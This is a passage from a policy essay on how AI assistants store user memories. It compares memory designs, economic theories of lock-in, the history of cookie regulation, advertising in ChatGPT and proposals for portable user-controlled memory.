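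| Design | What happens to the diagnosis in March | Could it reach the landlord's letter in June? | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off until requested | The assistant does not save it | No | Anything she didn't think to save |
| On for one purpose only | It stays with her letters to her employer | No | Useful connections between tasks |
| Separate stores for health and work | It goes into one store or both | Only if the software uses the wrong store | Some convenience, and time spent correcting mistakes |
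| Asking about sensitive details | The assistant saves it only if she agrees | Yes, if she agreed | A few interruptions |
| Automatic expiry | The assistant saves it for a set time | Yes, if the time has not run out | Old facts that are still true |

Memory that saves only what users ask it to save is the easiest to understand, but it lacks information people assume it has. OpenAI makes this complaint about its own first version, comparing it to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. Forgetting can also be dangerous. Frazier and Joseph describe a user who once told an agent to forget a peanut allergy and later ends up in hospital after it orders lunch. They add that the agent might have had the allergy in memory and failed to use it. So even permanent storage would not have fully protected the user, and the agent would have done better to ask about allergies before ordering.

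ChatGPT users can already limit memory to one purpose by creating a project. A project can have its own memory that neither uses nor adds to the user's other chats, although OpenAI's agent for longer tasks does not work in such projects. Firefox separates cookies by site automatically, whereas ChatGPT users have to create a project first. Few people would do that to get help with one email, as the woman with Crohn's disease wanted.

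Separate memory stores work best when the information arrives through separate channels. Anthropic designed Claude so that it neither saves anything from a chat in which it has used the customer's linked financial accounts nor searches that chat later. ChatGPT's mobile apps let people stay signed in to two accounts, each with its own memory, which could keep work apart from home. But OpenAI also lets people connect their personal and work email to the same conversation, which mixes the two again. An email about illness and working hours belongs in both stores, so the software would have to guess where to put it.

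Claude comes closest to asking about sensitive details. The first time it declines to save one, it shows a notice offering to turn on a setting that allows it to. After that, it shows a notice each time it saves such a detail, and turning the setting off removes the sensitive details it has saved. It never stores some things, such as immigration status and criminal history. But one setting covers health, religion, politics, gender identity and other subjects. Someone who turns it on so that Claude can take a gluten allergy into account in recipes, an example Anthropic gives, also allows Claude to store their political views. Asking about the allergy alone would record a more specific choice.

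Expiry limits how much an assistant accumulates, but it would not have helped here unless the period was very short. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn deletion off. Even at the shortest setting, the March email could still be stored in early June. For some business customers, Claude deletes entries that haven't been updated within the employer's retention period, so an entry that Claude keeps updating could last indefinitely.

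A combination would probably work better than any one of these. An assistant could save ordinary preferences automatically, keep other details within the task they came from, ask about each sensitive one by name, and let anything it no longer uses expire. The lease example supports this arrangement, but a trial might show that users find even a few questions too many.

### The case for leaving memory on

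The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, defends personalization in general. The argument in its paper *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* supports having memory on by default, though the paper does not say so outright. Daniel Castro, who wrote the paper, wants people to be able to delete memories and opt out "when appropriate". He opposes constant permission prompts for routine personalization and wants lawmakers to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself".

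Castro starts from the economist Herbert Simon's point that people have limited attention. Nobody can examine every option, so software that remembers what people need can make them freer in practice. He adds that customers get frustrated when a service forgets them, and that fears about new technology often fade. In the 2000s, campaigners called the radio tags in shops "spy chips", but similar tags are now common in hotel keys and contactless cards. People say in surveys that they worry about data collection, yet they keep using and paying for personalized services.

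There is a good case for some memory by default. People who need their assistant to allow for a disability would otherwise have to explain it repeatedly, and those who struggle with settings pages are the least likely to turn memory on. Castro is also right that a prompt for every detail would make an assistant tiresome.

Castro's evidence about what people want is weaker. If a service remembers everyone unless they object, continued use shows that people tolerate the default, not that they would have chosen it. Responses to pre-ticked boxes on cookie banners had the same weakness. Fears about new technology also don't always fade because they were wrong. Castro likens today's concerns about AI memory to earlier anxieties, including those about browser cookies, but Holtman's 1995 warning about cookies soon came true.

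Rules aimed only at harmful outcomes also work only if someone notices the harm. If a landlord rejects an applicant after reading about her illness, the applicant may never learn the reason, let alone trace it to an email from March. The transparency Castro calls for would help, although ChatGPT's list of the sources behind an answer can be incomplete.

Castro also wants rules to distinguish low-risk features from risky ones, which fits a default that saves a preference for short letters but asks before saving a diagnosis. The harder disagreement is about inference, which he does not consider a problem in itself. Asking before saving a diagnosis does little to protect a user if the assistant can freely infer one from her recipes and appointments.

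## Is it still early enough to change how assistant memory is built and used?

Companies could still change most of how assistant memory works without much disruption. The feature dates only from 2024, and each company runs its own version. The use of memory in advertising is becoming harder to change. OpenAI now uses memories to help select the ads that some ChatGPT users see, and other businesses have begun to build on those ads. Economists have argued since the 1980s about why some early choices become hard to undo, and their theories help show which parts of memory are still easy to change.

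### How a small lead becomes permanent

In the best-known account, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the Stanford economic historian Paul David calls a series of changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including accidents, can strongly influence where it ends. His example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his machine so that its metal typebars would jam less often. The gunmaker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were hardly more than 5,000 machines with this layout in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with the most useful letters in a single row.

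Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors designed it for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought the keyboard that typists knew, which led more typists to learn it. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David identifies three conditions behind this. The parts of the system, the machine and the typist's training, had to fit together. The system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. And some of the investment was hard to reverse, because retraining typists was expensive. Changing the keys was cheap for a factory, so manufacturers adapted to typists.

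W. Brian Arthur, also at Stanford, turned the idea into a model. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines buyers who choose one after another between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose that the buyers who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, and that every earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. If n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, these buyers will choose B anyway once

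8 + 0.1 × n(B) > 10 + 0.1 × n(A)

This happens when B is more than 20 adopters ahead. From then on everyone chooses B. Which technology first gets that far ahead depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive.

Intervening early costs less. With the same numbers, a government would have to pay slightly more than 1 to win back a buyer who prefers A when B leads by 30 adopters, but more than 98 when B leads by 1,000. Arthur (1989) concludes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change such an outcome, and that the winner is not necessarily the more efficient technology.

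### When is lock-in a mistake?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people use the term "path dependence" for three different situations. An early choice may last and do no harm. It may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Or it may last even though people knew of a better alternative and could have reached it. In their view, only the third is an avoidable error and means that the market failed, and they consider it very difficult to prove. The proof has to include the cost of getting everyone to switch, because keeping the old technology is no mistake if switching costs more than it is worth.

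They also dispute the keyboard example. David relied partly on US Navy experiments in which faster typing on a rival keyboard covered the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis had already criticized that case in a 1990 paper. Kay (2013) finds in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that the layout was an efficient response to the technical problems of its time. David answers in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the policy implications of his theory are subtler than his critics presume.

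Third-party cookies meet part of Liebowitz and Margolis's standard for an avoidable error. Engineers had written down an alternative by 1996, and it was feasible, since Safari blocked most of these cookies from 2003 and people kept using the browser. But nobody has shown that the benefits of the change would have exceeded the losses. The British regulator's tests of Chrome measured how much publishers would lose but produced no comparable figure for users' gains in privacy.

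David's conditions fit the new cookie header of 2000, because browsers and websites had to adopt it together, like keyboards and typists. They don't fit the default cookie setting, which a browser maker could change alone, so the old default must have lasted for some other reason.

### Knowing too little, then too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote, in a passage Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

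The privacy risk of cookies was recognized earlier than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. Holtman described cross-site tracking in December 1995, a month before DoubleClick was incorporated, but this was a prediction rather than evidence. Even in 1997, Kristol could not name an actual violation of privacy, while the advertising networks could already cite their income.

Genus and Stirling list several remedies that Collingridge proposed instead of better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. These remedies include keeping other options open, making technologies less sensitive to error and managing how entrenched they become. Collingridge also thought that people who knew little about a new technology could still avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions, and this is the best reason to consult the history of cookies.

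### A test from the cookie case

Changing the cookie default became costly once other companies' income depended on third-party cookies. By the end of the 1990s, advertising networks had built a large business on them. When Google tested removing them in 2024, publishers' revenue fell sharply.

But a technology can sometimes be changed even when other companies earn money from it. Apple restricted tracking on iPhones in 2021, although Meta expected to lose billions of dollars as a result. Apple did not share that loss. Netscape and Microsoft, by contrast, sold server software to companies that wanted advertising, and Google sold the advertising itself. A useful test for assistant memory is therefore whether other companies earn money from it, and whether the company that controls it would also lose money if it were restricted.

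### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. It had added memory to ChatGPT 22 months earlier. People on the free plan and the cheap Go plan may see ads, while the more expensive plans have none.

When OpenAI announced advertising in the UK, it did not say whether memories help to choose the advertisements. According to its help page, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to select an advertisement if a user has turned on both memory and personalized advertising. Users can switch off this use of past chats and memory separately. OpenAI promises not to place advertisements near conversations about health or politics, and not to give advertisers anyone's chats or memories. It does not explain whether a stored diagnosis could help to select an advertisement in an unrelated conversation,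 such as one about a lease.

The rules are different in Europe, where advertising was due to start in the last week of August, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's European privacy policy requires consent for personalized advertising, including the use of earlier chats. Generic advertising relies on the company's legitimate interests and uses the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. According to the October version of the help page, personalized advertisements are not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

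Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI will ask people to opt in before it personalizes their ads. The article does not name a region, but it was published as the European launch approached, so the opt-in may apply only in Europe.

The number of ChatGPT advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, puts the total number of countries with ChatGPT ads at 89. The Information gives 83, but its figures of 63 countries in September and 26 new ones add up to 89.

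Other companies are building services around these advertisements. In September OpenAI announced connections to HubSpot, which makes marketing software, and Shopify, a platform for online shops, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists ten companies that help advertisers work out which sales came from ChatGPT, and three more that send advertisers' sales data to OpenAI.

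Rijo (2026) reports in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* that the advertising company StackAdapt now offers to find people who have seen an advertisement in ChatGPT and show them more advertisements on television and websites. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. StackAdapt cannot identify individual viewers from totals, so it must match them some other way, perhaps by recognizing people who clicked and then visited the advertiser's website. Rijo found no explanation of how or where the matching happens.

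OpenAI shares identifiers with marketing partners to promote its own products. The partners can match these to a person's account or activity on their services, much as companies do in cookie syncing. OpenAI says the information it shares includes whether someone has signed up for the free plan. It acknowledges that this sharing counts as targeted advertising under some American state laws, and people can opt out.

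### Does anyone's income depend on memory yet?

Other companies clearly earn money from advertising in ChatGPT, but it is much less clear that they need its memory. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* reports an early result in which WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than its average for paid search. The figure comes from a measurement company that works with OpenAI, and it does not separate the effect of memory from that of the current conversation. Someone who asks ChatGPT about losing weight has already revealed most of what an advertiser needs to know. OpenAI also launched advertising in Europe without personalizing it, so it evidently thought it could sell advertisements without using memory.

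The second half of the test is less reassuring, because advertisers are OpenAI's own customers and OpenAI would share any loss if it stopped using memory to choose advertisements. That makes it more like Google than like Apple.

In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to personalize advertisements and posts on Facebook and Instagram. It left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at first, and said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion and politics for advertising. Meta had an advertising business long before it had an assistant, so it did not have to create a new market. Its existing advertisers would benefit from the chats without doing anything differently. They may never learn how much of their income comes from the chats, but they would notice if results got worse.

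Training creates a different kind of dependence. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user objects. This can become hard to undo even if no outside company earns money from it. A company can delete a note in seconds, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned from one person's conversations, and training a new model without them is expensive. This is close to David's third condition, an investment that is hard to reverse.

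Connected apps could eventually bring in many more companies. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting AI systems to services such as calendars, email and file storage. New America describes a possible form of shopping in which a person's agent sends a shop a bundle of information, including payment details, loyalty memberships and a budget, and the shop's agent replies with an offer. Walmart has discussed plans for agents that negotiate with customers' agents in this way. If shops used these bundles to set prices and offers, they would have the same interest in detailed memories that advertisers had in third-party cookies. This kind of shopping is still mostly a plan, and New America mentions one agent that took an hour to order cupcakes.

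### Moving to another assistant

An assistant that knows someone well is more useful to them than a new one. New America describes a "context flywheel" in which an agent becomes harder to leave as it collects more information, so context may protect large companies from competition better than model quality does.

In Arthur's model, buyers benefit when more people choose the same technology, so one technology can take the whole market. Assistant memory is different because a person benefits from it mainly through their own past use. It may keep existing customers from switching, but it gives new customers no reason to choose the same assistant unless the company also uses everyone's chats to improve its models.

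Moving the notes is also easier than retraining a typist, because the notes are mostly ordinary sentences that any language model can read. Anthropic's import feature for Claude, introduced in October 2025, works without an agreement with the other company. The user asks the old assistant to write out what it remembers and pastes the answer into Claude.

The result is only as complete as the old assistant's answer. Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's settings showed about half of what it had stored, and an assistant asked to list its memories may not do better. The list also omits the old conversations, the permissions the user gave to connected apps and, often, the reasons for each note. For example, the note "Prefers short, formal letters" may have applied only to letters about work. Copying the notes does not delete the originals, so if the woman with Crohn's disease copies hers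 to a new assistant, two companies will have a record of her illness until she deletes the old one.

A downloaded archive of chats preserves more, but the new assistant has to draw its own conclusions from it. Some people might prefer that, because a profile full of mistakes is not worth moving and starting again is one of the few reliable ways to get rid of a wrong inference.

### A memory that belongs to the user

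Some researchers would rather keep one memory outside every assistant. In March 2026 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI held a workshop on this idea with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) calls the proposal a Human Context Protocol. An assistant would have to ask the user's own store for information each time it needed some. With the letter to the landlord, the parts would work roughly like this:

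| Part | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Memory store | Hold "prefers short, formal letters" and "has Crohn's disease", each with its date, source and a level of confidence |
| Authorization service | Check that this assistant may read writing preferences but not health information |
| Context router | Select the note about short letters and send nothing else |
| Audit log | Record which assistant read which note, and when |
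| Common interface | Let other assistants search, add, change or delete notes under the same system of permissions |

The design separates what users have stated from what software has inferred about them, and lets them see and correct the inferences. This would prevent one assistant from passing a guess to another as fact.

Earlier systems for personal data stores had similar aims and attracted few users. Stanford HAI attributes this to the effort of running one's own store and a shortage of compatible services. Language models remove some of that effort, because people can now state and change their preferences in ordinary words. A commercial obstacle remains, because the companies best able to build a rich memory also gain most from keeping it to themselves. Another obstacle is technical. Most current memory systems send notes to a model on a company's servers to summarize and filter them,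 so a store that the user controls could still expose its contents.

Portability has support from groups that agree on little else. New America wants legislators to require it eventually, with permissions that users can withdraw topic by topic. ITIF, which opposes most early restrictions on personalization, also wants profiles to be portable between services so that customers are not locked into one.

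### How portability could bring back tracking

A memory that many companies can read could recreate the sharing that made third-party cookies harmful. If it showed every company the same account number, it would work like the single browser identifier that Montulli rejected. Giving each company a different number would help, but the notes can also identify people. A small town may have only one bookkeeper with Crohn's disease who is about to renew a lease, so two companies with those facts could match their records without any number.

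The permissions also protect users less than they appear to. Revoking a company's access stops it from reading the store again, but doesn't delete what it has already copied. The audit log records that a shop read someone's budget, but not what the shop did with that information. Stanford HAI acknowledges that misuse could spread from one system to another and calls for enforceable limits on secondary use.

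Companies could also demand more access than they need. A shop might offer a discount to anyone who shares their assistant's entire memory, just as some newspapers charge readers who refuse tracking. If every shop and website asked, people would face requests like today's consent banners, but with much more at stake. Portability is therefore safer when people use it to switch assistants than when it gives many companies ongoing access. Switching requires only one transfer, after which the old company can delete its copy.

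### Twenty-five years from warning to fine

The table shows how long European regulation of cookies took, counting from Holtman's warning:

| Event | Date | Time since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Holtman warns of tracking across sites | December 1995 | |
| EU law gives users a right to refuse | July 2002 | 6½ years |
| EU law requires consent | November 2009 | 14 years |
| European Court of Justice rejects pre-ticked boxes | October 2019 | 24 years |
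| France fines Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for setting cookies without consent | December 2020 | 25 years |

Much of the delay came after the law changed. Legislators took 14 years to require consent, and the first large fines came 11 years after that. The United States acted sooner in one case, Google's 2012 settlement over Safari, but not under a law about cookies.

Assistant memory starts from a different position in Europe, because the GDPR already applied when OpenAI introduced the feature in April 2024. The law's effect will depend on how soon authorities enforce it. If that took as long as it did with the consent requirement, the first serious penalty over memory would come in 2035. It could well come sooner, since authorities now have stronger powers and have already fined the company behind Replika. But the comparison suggests that new legislation would achieve little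 if regulators took another decade to enforce it.

### The case for waiting

Early rules can lock in a focus on the wrong thing. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that new technologies are still changing, and that their effects become visible only once many people use them. In 2024, for example, ChatGPT's memory was a list of short facts, and a rule about such lists would have missed the profile that ChatGPT now writes in the background. The EU's cookie rule has the same problem, since it can apply to notes on a laptop but not to more extensive notes on a company's servers.

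ITIF argues that rigid, pre-emptive restrictions would slow useful improvements and weaken competition, and that regulators should respond to demonstrable harms. Advertising also pays for a service that many people use for free. OpenAI does offer a free version without ads, but it allows fewer messages and lacks some tools.

The argument for waiting until harm is proven is strongest for features that companies can easily change later. It is weaker for advertising and training, where waiting may make it harder to act. In 1997, the absence of known violations was a fair reason to doubt that third-party cookies did harm. By the time DoubleClick planned to add names to its records, a large industry depended on those cookies.

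New America draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It wants to use the period before agents become common to gather evidence and build in protections. But it also warns against treating the technology's success as inevitable, so its position is closer to ITIF's than it first appears. Both want rules that fit the actual risk, and they disagree mainly about whether the public should have to wait for protections until someone has been harmed.

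### What one bad example can prove

Cookies are a poor sample because people still discuss them for having led to widespread tracking, while the warnings about other technologies that came to nothing are mostly forgotten. Castro's example of radio tags in shops is one of those warnings, and anyone who chose it as the only precedent for assistant memory would reach a much calmer conclusion. David had the same reservation about his own example, writing that the story of the keyboard alone "does not establish how much of the world works this way".

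More examples of lock-in would not answer the objection, since people remember such cases because something got stuck. Railway track width is one such case. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, railways have nearly always copied the track width of connecting lines, even when their engineers preferred another. To estimate how often early warnings come true, a researcher would have to collect warnings as people made them and follow up all of them, including the false alarms.

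The history of cookies is more useful for comparing what happened under different conditions. Safari and Chrome had different defaults for the same kind of tracking, and their makers had different sources of income. Apple's decision to restrict tracking on iPhones shows that even a profitable practice can be restricted when the company in charge has little to lose. These comparisons suggest how tracking became hard to remove, but they cannot show how likely memory is to follow the same course. They therefore justify precautions that would do little harm if the fears proved wrong, but not a ban on memory.

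### What would be cheap now and costly later

Several precautions meet that standard, although their costs differ:

| Rule | Cost now | What could make it costly later |
|---|---|---|
| Record where each note came from and whether the user stated it | A little more storage and some engineering | Years of merged summaries with no record of their sources |
| Use memory for advertising only if the user opts in | Some advertising income, though OpenAI launched in Europe without it | Prices and budgets that assume advertisers can use memory |
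| Stop outside companies from learning which people saw an advertisement | Little, if advertisers really receive only totals | Companies whose business depends on matching those people |
| Ask before training on a user's chats | Less training data | Expensive models that have already learned from the chats |
| Let users export notes with their dates and sources | Agreement on a format | Many products built around incompatible formats |

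The rule on outside companies is probably the most urgent, because StackAdapt already sells a service that depends on recognizing who saw an advertisement. It would also be fairly easy to justify, since it would hold OpenAI to roughly what it already promises. The rule on training would be harder on AI companies, which could reasonably argue that models would improve more slowly if many people refused.

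Other decisions can wait because a company can change them later with a software update. These include how long it keeps a note, how it words a question and which subjects it treats as sensitive. Trials would help it choose well. Legislators could leave those details open while they settle who may earn money from an assistant's memory.
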